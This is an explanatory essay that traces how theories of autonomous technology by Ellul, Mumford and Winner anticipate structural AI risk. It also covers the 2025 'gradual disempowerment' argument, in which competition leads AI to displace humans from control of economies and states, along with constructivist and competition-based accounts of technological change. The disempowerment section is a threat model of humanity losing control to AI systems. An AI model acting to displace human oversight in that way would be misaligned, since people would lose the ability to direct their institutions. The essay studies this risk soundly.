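# What theories of autonomous technology anticipated about structural AI risk

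## What did the critics of autonomous technology claim, and what is gradual disempowerment?

Autonomous technology is the thesis that technological change as a whole follows its own course and escapes deliberate human direction. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, the American historian Lewis Mumford and the American political theorist Langdon Winner developed the best-known versions of the thesis between the 1950s and the 1970s. They thought people had lost control of modern technology even though people designed, bought and ran every piece of it, so their argument did not require machines with wills of their own.

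Gradual disempowerment is a much newer argument about artificial intelligence (AI). Six researchers gave it that name in January 2025. They hold that people could permanently lose influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces them in one function after another, without AI ever suddenly seizing power. This clearly resembles what the critics of autonomous technology claimed. How close the resemblance is depends on what each writer claimed, and the older writers used several words in senses that a modern reader will not expect.

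### The three critics

Ellul, a professor at Bordeaux who had been a leader in the French resistance, published his main book on the subject in French in 1954. Elwell (2026) writes in *Technique and Control*, a study of Ellul's sociology, that the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended the book to an American research centre, which led to the English edition, *The Technological Society* (1964). The book is about technique, Ellul's term for every method that people choose for its efficiency, in any field. Machines are only one part of it. Elwell divides technique into physical technology, organisation and the mental habit of looking for the best means to a set goal. A supermarket has all three: the barcode scanner, the rota that matches cashiers to expected queues, and the manager who judges each shelf by what it earns per metre.

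Ellul claimed that technique has become the environment people live in, and that nobody can check or guide its growth. People built the technical order as a buffer against nature, he wrote, and it then "evolved autonomously" until they had contact with little else. They escaped hunger and cold but became subject to artificial necessities that were just as hard. The means grew so large that people forgot what they were for. On the book's jacket, the publisher described this as happening "not by design but by drift". Ellul also rejected the proposed cures. He dismissed the humanists who hoped to master technology with an extra dose of soul as idealists. Some technicians of the day expected "thinking machines" to mediate between people and their technical surroundings, but he considered those machines to be more technique.

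Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, argued that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since the late Neolithic. Democratic technics is small-scale production that stays under the direction of the craftsman or farmer, even when they use machines. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings gathered scattered work under a single command. For most of history it was powerful but fragile, because villages resisted it, chains of command broke, and workers disobeyed. Mumford's central claim was that automation had removed the last of these weaknesses, and that authority had passed from a visible ruler to "the system itself", in which managers and scientists were as trapped as everyone else. He argued that people went along because the system offered everyone food, housing, medical care and entertainment, provided that they took what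 it supplied and asked for nothing else, a bargain he called a bribe. He insisted that he was giving a warning and not a prediction.

Mumford's best-known term is the megamachine, a large organisation of people who work like the parts of one machine. In *The First Megamachine* (1966), he argued that the labour force behind the Great Pyramid was literally a machine. It met a classic engineering definition, in which resistant parts, each with a special function, transmit motion and perform work under human control. He put the force at a hundred thousand men, or roughly 10,000 horsepower, with a bureaucracy of scribes and overseers as its transmission gear. They built a pyramid whose sides, each 755 feet long, differ by less than eight inches. A parcel warehouse in December is a modest modern example. The pickers walk the route shown on a handset, at the pace it sets, and the firm can replace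 any of them by morning.

Mumford then developed the argument in two volumes. The first, *The Myth of the Machine* (1967), described a belief, surviving from the age of the pyramids, that the machine is irresistible and ultimately good for anyone who does not oppose it. The second, *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), continued the account to his own time. According to a reviewer for The New York Review of Books, Mumford traced the modern form of this belief to a "mechanical world picture" that emerged in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

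In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) examined technology out of control as a theme in political thought, through the work of Ellul, Mumford and many others. His central claim is that technical systems settle how people live much as laws do, but without the debate that a law would get, and that these systems have become too complex for people to understand. He argued that more data will not help, because people lack the bearings to make sense of it. He also criticized studies that show how a technology changes society and then conclude that mankind must decide whether the change is for good or ill, because they still leave "poor mankind" with the problem.

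Winner also introduced the term reverse adaptation, which means changing human ends to fit the technical means available. For example, someone buys a step-counting watch to feel healthier, but a year later is walking around the kitchen late at night to reach a daily step target. Their aim has changed from feeling healthier to reaching a number the watch can count.

### How determinist were they?

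Technological determinism is the family of views that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. A hard determinist would say that once cheap phones could reach the internet, distracted family dinners were inevitable, whatever parents, schools or manufacturers decided. A soft determinist would say that smartphones pushed families toward distracted dinners but left them some room to resist, for instance by leaving their phones in a basket by the door.

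Ellul is close to a hard determinist. He thought it vanity to pretend that anyone could guide the technical world, and Elwell reports that academics commonly accuse Ellul of determinism. His work is still cited, however. Elwell counted one citation of *The Technological Society* in 1964, 352 in 2020 and 321 in 2024, though he allows that some of these may be only passing references to determinism.

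Mumford is much less deterministic than Ellul. The myth in the title of *The Myth of the Machine* is that the machine is irresistible, which implies that people can resist it, and the book's jacket describes the errors of the age as "not inevitable". Winner is harder to place. He gave one section of his book to determinism and another to "technological drift", a looser idea in which change has uncertain and unintended results. But he also wrote that the disruptions of modern life had looked inevitable only because nobody had asked about other possibilities, which a hard determinist could not say. Scholars of technology later turned against determinism in general, and the reputations of all three critics suffered, although the charge fits Ellul far better than Mumford or Winner.

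### The thesis they shared

What the three have in common is narrower than determinism. People make every single choice about technology, yet nobody chooses the whole.

In a hypothetical town, a family buys a car because the bus is slow. A supermarket moves to the ring road because its customers now drive, and the council cuts the bus because fewer people ride it. Someone makes each decision for a sensible reason, but thirty years later nobody in the town can buy milk without a car, an outcome nobody proposed. Mumford was already complaining in 1964 that a glut of motor cars was destroying cities.

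Systemic autonomy means that nobody steers the overall course of technology, regardless of what individual machines can do. Agent autonomy is a single machine's ability to choose and carry out actions without step-by-step human direction. The town is an example of systemic autonomy even though none of its cars can drive itself. Today, "autonomous technology" usually means agent autonomy, as in autonomous vehicles or weapons, so the older books are easy to misread.

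The thesis does not fit everything the critics wrote. In Mumford's original megamachine, the Pharaoh gave the orders and punished disobedience with mutilation or death. Only the modern version, which has no visible king, is a whole that nobody chooses.

The three critics also attributed the same predicament to different causes, so their claims were not the same. Ellul attributed it to the nature of technique. Mumford blamed both human compulsions older than the wheel and a scientific outlook that left out the human personality. Swer (2004), in *Technics and (para)praxis*, argues that Freud's ideas underlay Mumford's views on mind, culture and history, which would explain why Mumford wrote about technology in the language of obsession. Winner put more weight on complexity and on the failure to think about technology politically.

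### Structural risk from AI

AI researchers identified a similar predicament by asking how AI might do harm. Through the 2010s they mostly gave two answers. Somebody could misuse a system, for example by making fake video for political disruption, or a system could behave in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that these answers left out a great deal because they covered only the last link in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the machine that failed. Technology also changes the incentives and surroundings in which everyone acts. Structural AI risk is harm from how AI changes incentives and institutions, even without an accident or a malicious user.

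Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and on one prominent reading this helped cause a war that few of them wanted. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the example illustrates what a structural cause would look like but doesn't prove that the railways were one. Their main example from AI is nuclear deterrence. If AI made it easier to track submarines and missiles, a state with purely defensive motives could come under pressure to strike early in a crisis, and any resulting war might involve no AI at all.

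They also test whether a risk is structural by asking whether the danger would fall if one person behaved differently. If the danger would stay about the same, the cause lies in the situation. They compare such a risk to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than whatever set the snow moving. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* on the web forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put the same idea in terms of blame, saying that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

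The categories overlap in practice. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, and the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The death was an accident, but the pressures on the engineers were an indirect, structural cause. Structural conditions can therefore contribute to AI risk, as well as being affected by AI.

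### The argument of 2025

Gradual disempowerment is structural risk on the largest scale. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), and a version appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The argument has six steps.

1. Economies, states and other large systems currently give people roughly what they want. Nothing in their nature guarantees this.
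2. Two things keep them in line. People steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also run on human labour and thought, and so have to serve people to some degree even when nobody is trying to steer.
3. If AI takes over the labour and thought, both of these controls weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
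5. Trouble spreads. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on changing the law, and the new law can make it richer.
6. If the systems go wrong together, people are likely to end up disempowered, meaning that they can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. In the extreme they might be unable to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" if it satisfies what people want, and they state that they are not claiming that present institutions are just. Their evidence for the second step is mostly economic. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% of it for more than a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Looms and calculators took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to others. The third step supposes that AI could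 outdo people at nearly all cognitive work, leaving them little to move on to.

The argument depends mostly on that third step. The stable labour share is good evidence that economies have needed people so far, but not of how an economy would behave once it stopped needing them, because no such economy has existed. Kulveit and colleagues concede this, writing that the effect is hard to recognise for that reason. The fourth step is less vulnerable to this objection because it would hold to some extent even if people kept most of their jobs.

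Competition is enough to cause all of this, even if no AI system wants power and no group of systems conspires. A manager who insists that humans make the decisions loses business to one who does not, and people who resist this pressure are eventually replaced by people who yield to it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but gradually lose almost all their say in economic decisions. Measured growth is high, but most of the activity behind it serves the operations of AI systems. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by standard measures, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. For example, a pensioner in a company town is relatively disempowered if her pension still buys groceries but the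 council listens only to the company, and her disempowerment becomes absolute when the company bids up rents until she cannot stay.

Kulveit and colleagues regard even the comfortable version as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources to ends of its own choosing. This is a value judgement, and someone could accept all of the economics and still think wealth without power a fair deal for humanity.

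### What counts as anticipation

An older claim anticipates one of these six steps only if it names the same cause and the same effect. With a looser test, a reader could find all six in the older books, because Ellul's concept of technique is broad enough to include almost any later worry, and all of these writers share a sense that people are losing control.

Even an argument that descends directly from Mumford can differ from that of Kulveit and colleagues. Brosnahan (2025), in *Totalitarian Technics*, applies the megamachine to AI scribes, the programs that record and summarise conversations between doctors and patients. He fears that they narrow doctors' attention to whatever a program can represent, and that doctors will decline into operators of a mechanical system. He may well be right, but his concern is that a way of paying attention leads to poorer care. Kulveit and colleagues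 argue that people lose influence over institutions because those institutions stop needing them.

Mumford's bribe comes closer. A population that enjoys every comfort but has no say looks much like one that is relatively disempowered, though the causes differ. A bribe makes sense only while the system still needs people's consent, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe what happens once that consent has stopped mattering. Mumford's remark that automation had freed the system from disobedient human workers comes closer still, because there he names a cause that they also name.

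## Why did scholars of technology turn against determinism?

Science and technology studies (STS), the study of how science, technology and society shape one another, was the obvious place for the ideas of Ellul, Mumford and Winner to develop. But in the 1980s many scholars in the field took up constructivism, which explains technologies by the social groups that design, interpret and use them. They came to regard determinism as a beginner's mistake. In a review of the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, Brian Martin wrote that many STS academics seem to struggle constantly to talk their students out of determinism.

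In 2015, Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who later helped to define structural AI risk, measured how hostile STS scholars were to determinism. He examined 60 highly ranked articles from three STS journals. Thirty-five took no explicit position on determinism, but 19 of the 25 that did (76%) were critical. Dafoe, however, had a theory of his own to defend against this consensus.

### The bicycle

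The best-known case for constructivism is the history of the bicycle told by the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) borrowed its method from the sociology of science, where David Bloor had proposed that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. In 1903, for example, a French physicist announced the discovery of N-rays, which do not exist. Under Bloor's rule, a sociologist must give a social explanation for physicists' belief in both N-rays and X-rays, rather than attributing the first to vanity or wishful thinking and the second to the fact that X-rays are real. Pinch and Bijker applied the rule to machines, so a historian could no longer explain a machine's success by saying that it worked, because people first had to agree on what counted as working.

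Pinch and Bijker called the literature on the philosophy of technology, the kind of writing the older critics produced, "rather disappointing" and suspended judgement on it until philosophers came up with more realistic models. They also criticized attempts to measure how far science drives technology. A study for the US Defense Department had found that most technological growth came from engineering and from projects with a set mission, and a later study funded by the National Science Foundation traced most of it to basic research. Pinch and Bijker thought such researchers had asked the wrong question, because they treated science and technology as if each were uniform, when people produce both in many different circumstances.

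Pinch and Bijker objected that the usual history of the bicycle starts from the design that won and works backwards. It draws a line from the boneshaker to the high-wheeled Ordinary, or penny-farthing, and then through Lawson's Bicyclette to the modern machine, so that each step looks like an improvement and the safer variants of the Ordinary look like amusing detours. Pinch and Bijker argued that nobody saw it that way at the time. The Xtraordinary (1878), the Facile (1879) and the Club Safety (1885) were serious rivals, and manufacturers sold some of these machines commercially. The Bicyclette, which looks like the ancestor of the modern bicycle, was a commercial failure.

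To explain why one design won, Pinch and Bijker began with relevant social groups, their term for groups whose members all attach the same meaning to a machine. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists four for the Ordinary: manufacturers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and anti-cyclists. Opposition to cycling could be violent. One touring clergyman complained that people threw stones at him and thrust sticks into his wheels, especially in villages where school had just finished. Women also faced moral disapproval. In 1885 a magazine advised a young lady that cycling was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church on Sunday.

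These groups saw the same object differently, which Pinch and Bijker called interpretive flexibility. Athletic young men saw the height of the Ordinary as a chance to show off, while women in long skirts and older men saw a risk of broken bones. Since a problem exists only if some group has it, the groups also disagreed about what needed fixing. John Dunlop offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration, but racing cyclists did not mind vibration, and many people thought the tyre ugly and impractical.

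Eventually the groups stop arguing and the design settles, which is called closure. Pinch and Bijker described two ways to reach it. In rhetorical closure, somebody declares the problem solved and the others accept it. The makers of the Facile bicycle advertised it as almost completely safe, and closure required only that buyers believed them. The other way is to redefine the problem, as happened when the case for air tyres shifted from vibration to speed. Spectators laughed when the tyres first appeared on a racing track, until they won. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university teaching notes, speed won over important groups that had never worried about vibration, and by 1898 people took the air tyre and the diamond-shaped frame for granted. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later assessment of the approach, says that design stops when the relevant groups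 accept that the machine works for them, whether or not it works "in some objective sense".

On Pinch and Bijker's account, the design of the safety bicycle took nineteen years to settle, from 1879 to 1898, and for much of that time a reasonable person could have expected a different design to prevail. This history is a good argument against the idea that each machine has one natural line of development.

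### Close up and far away

In 1988 the historian Thomas Misa noticed that scholars' conclusions about determinism depended on the scale they studied. Those who wrote about whole economies or long periods tended to conclude that technology determines the course of history, while those who studied one factory or one device found people quarrelling and changing their minds. Similarly, motorway traffic seen from a helicopter appears to flow steadily, even though each driver is making decisions.

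Misa's observation weakens both camps' arguments. A scholar who studies a single bicycle will almost certainly find choices, so finding them is weak evidence about technology as a whole. Mumford covered five thousand years in two volumes, and a history on that scale will miss most of the choices.

The two camps also meant different things by "determinism". In the early 1990s, the political scientist Bruce Bimber separated three meanings of technological determinism. On the nomological meaning, technology develops by fixed laws and society has to follow, so every society with computer networks would have ended up with email, whatever its culture. On the normative meaning, people judge technology only by standards such as efficiency. A firm adopts email because it is faster, and no one there thinks it is their job to ask whether faster is better. On the third meaning, technology has unintended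 consequences, such as the firm's staff answering messages at eleven at night. Bimber thought only the nomological meaning deserved the name, because in the normative version people's standards are the driving force, and a process full of surprises hardly follows a law.

The bicycle case refutes nomological determinism about bicycles but does much less to refute normative determinism. Dotson (2015) argues in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* that Ellul and Winner held only the normative kind. On this reading, they thought technology kept advancing on its own largely for social reasons, because societies stopped judging it by anything except efficiency, profit or a narrow idea of progress. If so, constructivists spent decades refuting a position that hardly anyone in their field held. Dotson is right about Winner but only half right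 about Ellul, who thought the process left people no way out even though its causes were social.

### Winner's reply to the constructivists

Winner answered the constructivists in his 1993 essay "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". A black box is a device that people use without asking what goes on inside, and the constructivists had promised to open it. Winner admired the care of their case studies but thought they had left out most of what made technology worth worrying about.

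He complained that they explained where a technology came from and then lost interest, although its effects on people's lives are usually the reason to care. He also asked who decides which groups are relevant. A historian who follows a dispute through its records will find the people who took part. In the hypothetical town that lost its bus, residents who couldn't drive may never have attended a meeting about the ring road, so they would be missing from the minutes, as would any option that powerful people kept off the agenda.

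Winner also had two deeper complaints. He suspected that technological change has dynamics that no study of particular groups and their immediate problems will reveal, which restates his earlier thesis in *Autonomous Technology* in milder words. And he thought that constructivists, having shown that every group sees a technology differently, had no way to say that one arrangement was better than another.

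Some sympathetic readers shared part of this worry. Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, also studied bicycles but questioned whether Pinch and Bijker's concepts could deal with conflict between groups, and added an account of the wider society in which people took up mountain bikes. Constructivists can therefore include the wider society, but doing so takes extra work because their method starts from one object and the people around it.

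### The low bridges of Long Island

Winner's most famous example had problems too. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), he argued that people can build power over others into physical things. His example was Robert Moses, the official who built many of New York's roads and parks between the 1920s and the 1970s. Winner wrote that Moses had some two hundred overpasses on Long Island built low to keep buses off his parkways. Poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, would then find it hard to reach places such as Jones Beach.

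Scholars loved the story and often garbled it. Winner took it from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, but *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) quotes a German sociologist who calls Moses an architect and has Winner noticing the bridges himself. Joerges found that Caro's evidence for the story came down to two conversations. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, said that Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, recalled measuring one that was eleven feet high at the kerb, not the fourteen he expected, and concluding that Moses had done it on purpose. Koppelman told Caro this almost half a century after Moses started building. Joerges knew of no earlier source for the motive.

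Joerges also doubted that the bridges kept low-income people away. A railway had connected Manhattan with Long Island since 1877, and ordinary roads ran beside and across the parkways. A stronger objection was that American parkways generally excluded buses and trucks. Joerges knew of only one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, so Moses could hardly have let buses in even if he had wanted to. Engineers also told Joerges that raising the bridges would have been very expensive. Moses himself wrote in 1951 that an 80-cent fare was sending low-income families to crowded Coney Island instead, which suggests that the fare kept more people away than the bridges did.

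Joerges still called Moses an undemocratic scoundrel, accepted that he shared the prejudices of his class, and reported that Moses had vetoed a branch railway to Jones Beach. The question of intent is also still open. In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella measured the overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway and found them lower than those on comparable parkways nearby, which makes Shapiro's account more believable. His measurements do not show that the bridges kept anyone off the beach who could otherwise have come by bus.

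Joerges refuted the claim that the low bridges were what excluded people, and he weakened the claim about motive, but he did not refute the view that technologies can favour some people over others. Winner himself had said that the most important cases do not depend on anyone's intention, because the advantage is built in long before anyone uses the technology. Joerges also claimed, without enough support, that almost any structure picked at random would turn out to control as little as the bridges did. He admitted in a footnote that examples were "peculiarly difficult" to give.

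The dispute over the bridge story matters even less for the thesis of autonomous technology, because the story is about control. In the story, Moses builds bridges to get a result he wants. Joerges divides theories of social change into those that explain events by somebody's design and those that explain them by many small actors adapting blindly to their circumstances, and he puts the bridge story in the first group. The thesis the older critics shared, that people make every choice but nobody chooses the overall result, fits much better in the second, so a reader could reject the whole story about Moses and still accept the thesis.

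Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied to Joerges in the same journal, and Joerges (1999) answered in *Scams Cannot be Busted*. Scholars still discuss the bridges despite this dispute. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), for example, return to them before analyzing social media algorithms.

### Why the public never followed

By about 2001 Winner had begun to complain that academics no longer thought it stylish to discuss whether technology is inevitable, although nearly everyone else still believed that they had to scramble to keep up with changes beyond anyone's judgement. Shaw Garlock's *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society* summarises this observation, which Winner made in "Where Technological Determinism Went". Winner granted that the new theories were useful for reconstructing past choices, but wrote that they "seem distinctly impotent" for present ones.

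This is a little unfair. Someone who learns that the bicycle could have turned out differently has some reason to think the same of the next machine. But knowing that a choice exists doesn't help much without knowing who can make it and how long they have. Historians might one day work out which doctors, insurers and software firms shaped a hospital's record system, but a nurse who has to start using it on Monday would have needed to know that two years ago to influence it.

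Winner held to this view for decades. In *The Democratic Shaping of Technology* (2021), his acceptance speech for a major prize from the leading STS society, he said that a growing number of books explain what has happened but leave people powerless to do much about it. His example was Shoshana Zuboff, who studied the rise of online surveillance for well over a decade before denouncing it in a book. He wished she had hired a van with a loudspeaker years earlier to warn people.

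Constructivists had not even persuaded the rest of the social sciences. Wajcman (2002) found in *Addressing technological change* that theories of social, cultural and economic change still mostly treated technology in determinist terms. Sally Wyatt (2008), another STS scholar, concluded in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* that her colleagues should stop waiting for determinism to go away. She thought the doctrine crude and disliked how it excuses people from responsibility for the technologies they make. But she argued that scholars could no longer dismiss it as crude or as false consciousness, because it helps to put technology beyond political control. She also teased STS scholars that they were all, in some sense, secretly determinists, since they would have nothing to study if technology did not change society.

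Dotson argues that belief in technological determinism can be self-fulfilling. People who think technology has its own course see government's job as helping everyone adapt, so they stop asking for a say. When nobody directs technology, it does start to determine how they live, which confirms the belief. His example is "agribusiness", a word that helped to make large-scale industrial farming in the United States seem inevitable in the mid-twentieth century. Government policy followed that view, and people who want smaller farms today have to fight the resulting subsidies. Dotson warns scholars against assuming that the public believes in determinism only because it hasn't read enough case studies. Daily life tends to confirm the belief, because most people encounter most technologies only after somebody else has settled the design.

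AI has made the gap between scholars and the public over determinism more obvious. In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, published in May 2026, the historian G. Pascal Zachary asks why public talk about AI stays determinist when specialists have rejected determinism for so long (Zachary, 2026). His main example is a video lecture that US Senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025. Sanders said everybody agrees that AI will transform the world, and that people disagree only about what the impact will be and who will gain or lose. Zachary thinks this treats AI as something like an alien force acting on society from outside. He writes that even the computer scientists who build AI talk as if it were at some level out of control, and that they propose "guardrails" but never ask whether people might design the motor.

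Zachary wonders whether constructivists have a public relations problem, their concepts are confused, or Sanders suffers from false consciousness. Wyatt had already found that last explanation inadequate. Zachary overstates the case against Sanders, who also called for a 32-hour week without loss of pay, higher taxes on the wealthy and health care that does not depend on a job. A strict determinist would see no point in proposing these policies. Sanders assumes that AI is coming but thinks politics can decide who benefits, which is at most soft determinism.

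Zachary ultimately recommends that scholars go back to Winner, and does not side with the constructivists. He quotes Winner's 2001 essay and says that nothing fundamental has changed since. As a thought experiment, he suggests using determinist analysis to study the limits that technological systems place on people, instead of ruling out determinism from the start.

### What the constructivists disproved

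The constructivists were right about individual machines. As Dotson points out, if technology followed a fixed path, every economically feasible invention would eventually get built, yet many promising ones were never developed. Anyone who says that a device had to take the form it did has to show why the alternatives failed. If the explanation is that the device worked better, they also have to say for whom.

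Constructivist studies did not test the larger claim that these choices together lead in a direction nobody chose. A constructivist could study the hypothetical town and find real choices everywhere, and the critics of autonomous technology would agree that the choices were real. But their claim was about where the town stood after thirty years, which a study of any one decision cannot settle.

Even the bicycle looks different at this scale. The groups that Pinch and Bijker describe argued about which bicycle to have, but the anti-cyclists wanted no bicycles at all. No change to the tyres or the frame could have satisfied them, and the argument was settled without them. The air tyre's success also fits both Ellul's account and the constructivist one. It won the argument by winning races, as someone who believes that the most efficient method always prevails would expect. A constructivist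 would reply that speed mattered only because racing cyclists had influence, and that a town of elderly people might have picked another machine.

Deciding between them would require comparing whole societies over long periods. The drift is weak if societies that turned down a technology went on living differently, and strong if they fell behind and had to adopt it after all. Constructivists seldom made such comparisons because their method begins with an object and the groups around it.

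But the critics had not tested the claim carefully either, and it may well be false. The historians who described a direct progression from the boneshaker to the modern bicycle knew which design had succeeded and left out its rivals. Mumford, who traced one pattern of power from the pyramids to the nuclear age, may have made the same mistake on a much larger scale.

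## What could make technology escape control when people make every choice?

Critics who called technology autonomous thought that sensible individual choices repeatedly lead to results nobody wanted. They thought countries with different rulers and religions move in much the same direction, and that people who dislike the result can't easily reverse it. Bad luck might explain one town ending up this way, but a recurring pattern needs another cause, and the critics never found a convincing one. Ellul wrote that the technical environment has "its own specific laws", but added that people are still ignorant of them.

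The older books, and the histories that followed them, contain four possible causes: unintended consequences, the inertia of large systems, material comfort, and competition. All four are real, but only competition explains why a society might have to accept an outcome it foresees and doesn't want.

### Drift, inertia and comfort

Winner gave the fullest account of unintended consequences. In what he called technological drift, a society accumulates unexpected effects and calls the result progress. He connected this with an old idea, found from the Stoics to the philosopher Hannah Arendt, that every action sets off a chain reaction the actor can't follow to its end. But he also noticed that many "unintended" effects were easy to foresee. For example, anyone could have predicted that cities would get louder, and could have limited the noise before it became a hazard.

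Winner argued that such effects are "not not intended", meaning that the original plan seldom included anything to prevent them. People expect a new technology to do more than its makers had in mind, and they accept the bad surprises while counting on the good ones. He called this a "voluntary determinism", which serves people well as long as they don't ask about the outcome too early. For example, social scientists began to ask how television affects children after children had been watching it for almost thirty years.

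This describes well how people are caught by surprise, but a drift caused only by surprises should have no consistent direction, whereas Ellul and Mumford described a steady move towards greater scale, speed and efficiency. People can also correct unexpected effects once they see them. Winner thought they rarely do because modern societies treat any restraint on innovation as taboo. If that is the only reason, a society without the taboo could stop the drift whenever it chose.

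Winner's idea of the technological imperative better explains the direction technology takes. A machine works only if people rearrange its surroundings to suit it, so whoever chooses a machine must also supply what he called the means to the means. Cars need fuel, repair shops and highways, so people who accept the car more or less have to accept these too. Winner quotes the historian David Landes on a similar chain in the industrial revolution. Textile machines created demand for steam engines, the engines created demand for coal and iron, and all of these created demand for railways, which needed more iron. But people can still decline the car, and the imperative doesn't apply to a country that does.

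The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electricity systems, argued that people can shape a technology fairly freely while it is young. As it grows, it gathers investment, trained staff and customers who depend on it, and it becomes much harder to change. Hughes called this technological momentum. American cities that spread out to suit the car are an example, because rebuilding them more compactly would be expensive.

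Momentum explains why a system stays on course, but not who set the course or why so many countries took the same one. It also fails to protect systems from better rivals, as it failed to protect canals from the railways. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Allan Dafoe argued that scholars probably overstate how much early choices lock a society in, because some technical paths were always more workable than others. His example was neural networks, the type of program behind most current AI. Researchers had key ideas for training them long before computing was cheap enough to make much use of them. Once it was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody would probably have found the ideas around then anyway.

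Mumford's "magnificent bribe" of material comfort explains why people go along with a loss of control they can see happening. Older tyrannies kept the good things for a few. Modern technology, Mumford argued, distributed them on the democratic principle that everyone should have a share, and this gave it a hold over the whole community that no pharaoh had. He thought the goods were real and many of them admirable, but he objected that "once one opts for the system no further choice remains". For example, a family in the town that lost its bus has forty breakfast cereals to choose from but can't choose to shop within walking distance.

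However, a bribe works only on people who want what it offers, and a community that preferred its old ways could turn it down. The desire for comfort also doesn't explain weapons. Mumford himself observed that, judging by national budgets, most of the effort went into instruments of destruction. He attributed this to irrational compulsion, but a simpler explanation is that countries arm themselves because they fear their neighbours' missiles.

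The older critics noticed competition. Mumford warned that the system might exterminate people to provide national security. Ellul, as Dafoe summarises him, thought that people do choose, but under pressure from the demands of their circumstances. Neither worked out where the pressure comes from or when it might be weak.

### Dafoe's theory of competition

In the 2015 article where he counted STS papers for and against determinism, Dafoe also proposed a theory he called military-economic adaptationism. In this theory, military and economic competition selects which technologies and social forms survive, and so keeps the long-run course of technology within narrow limits.

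Dafoe started from the idea that history doesn't look like the sum of what people were trying to do. If it were, its long trends would mostly be things people wanted. Yet farming spread across most of the world even though it gave rise to inequality and war and probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. Critics of determinism have long argued that a new technology only opens a door, and people decide whether to walk through it. Dafoe agreed that technology opens the door, but replied that military and economic competition "forces us through".

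The process starts when a new technology appears and most groups ignore it, as they are free to do. One group uses it and becomes richer or stronger. Its neighbours then have to copy that group or gradually lose land, customers or people to it. Nobody has to want the overall result, and the group that moved first may come to regret it as much as the others do.

Technology escapes control in this way only under three conditions. The technology must give its users a real advantage in wealth or force. At least one group must be willing to use it. And the groups must compete closely enough that those who fall behind lose the resources they need to keep living as they do. If any of these is missing, people keep their freedom to choose. They can choose freely among styles of opera, for example, because no style gives a state more wealth or force.

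Where all three hold, technologies that add to wealth and power will spread in the long run even if most people dislike them. A society can refuse such a technology, but only until a rival is able and willing to exploit the resulting difference in wealth or power. Competition doesn't constrain choices that have no effect on wealth or power, so the detailed history of a technology can still be full of real choices.

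Dafoe uses that third implication to accommodate the constructivists. He treats both his own theory and theirs as special cases of a more general one, sociotechnical selectionism, in which some pressure always determines which technologies last. The pressure on bicycles in the 1890s included the tastes of people who raced them, while the pressure on artillery came mostly from opponents' artillery.

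Dafoe describes the pressures as layers, with one person's ideas and habits at the bottom, followed by culture, military and economic competition, and the natural environment. Someone who invents a new kind of art can make it freely at home. To spread it everywhere, they need money and the tolerance of people who dislike it, so the next layers start to matter. The highest layers rarely take effect but can override everything below them, since even a civilisation that beats all its neighbours can exhaust its own soil.

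Misa had already noticed that scholars' views of determinism depend on the scale they study. Dafoe uses the tides to argue that scholars who study small scales shouldn't dismiss larger patterns. In his example, some scientists explain waves by wind and others by thrown rocks. Another scientist has travelled the world and noticed that the water is highest when the moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss this "moon determinism" just because that scientist can't yet explain how the moon raises the water.

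Competition is often hard to see, though, because most decisions about technology are made under no immediate threat of invasion or bankruptcy. Dafoe explains its influence through vicarious selection, a term he takes from a historian of aviation. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel so that they can reject bad designs cheaply and in private, without building and crashing planes. Governments and firms do something similar when they imagine what a rival would do to them. A company that automates its warehouse after a consultant warns the board about rivals has responded to competition, even if it hasn't yet lost any customers to them.

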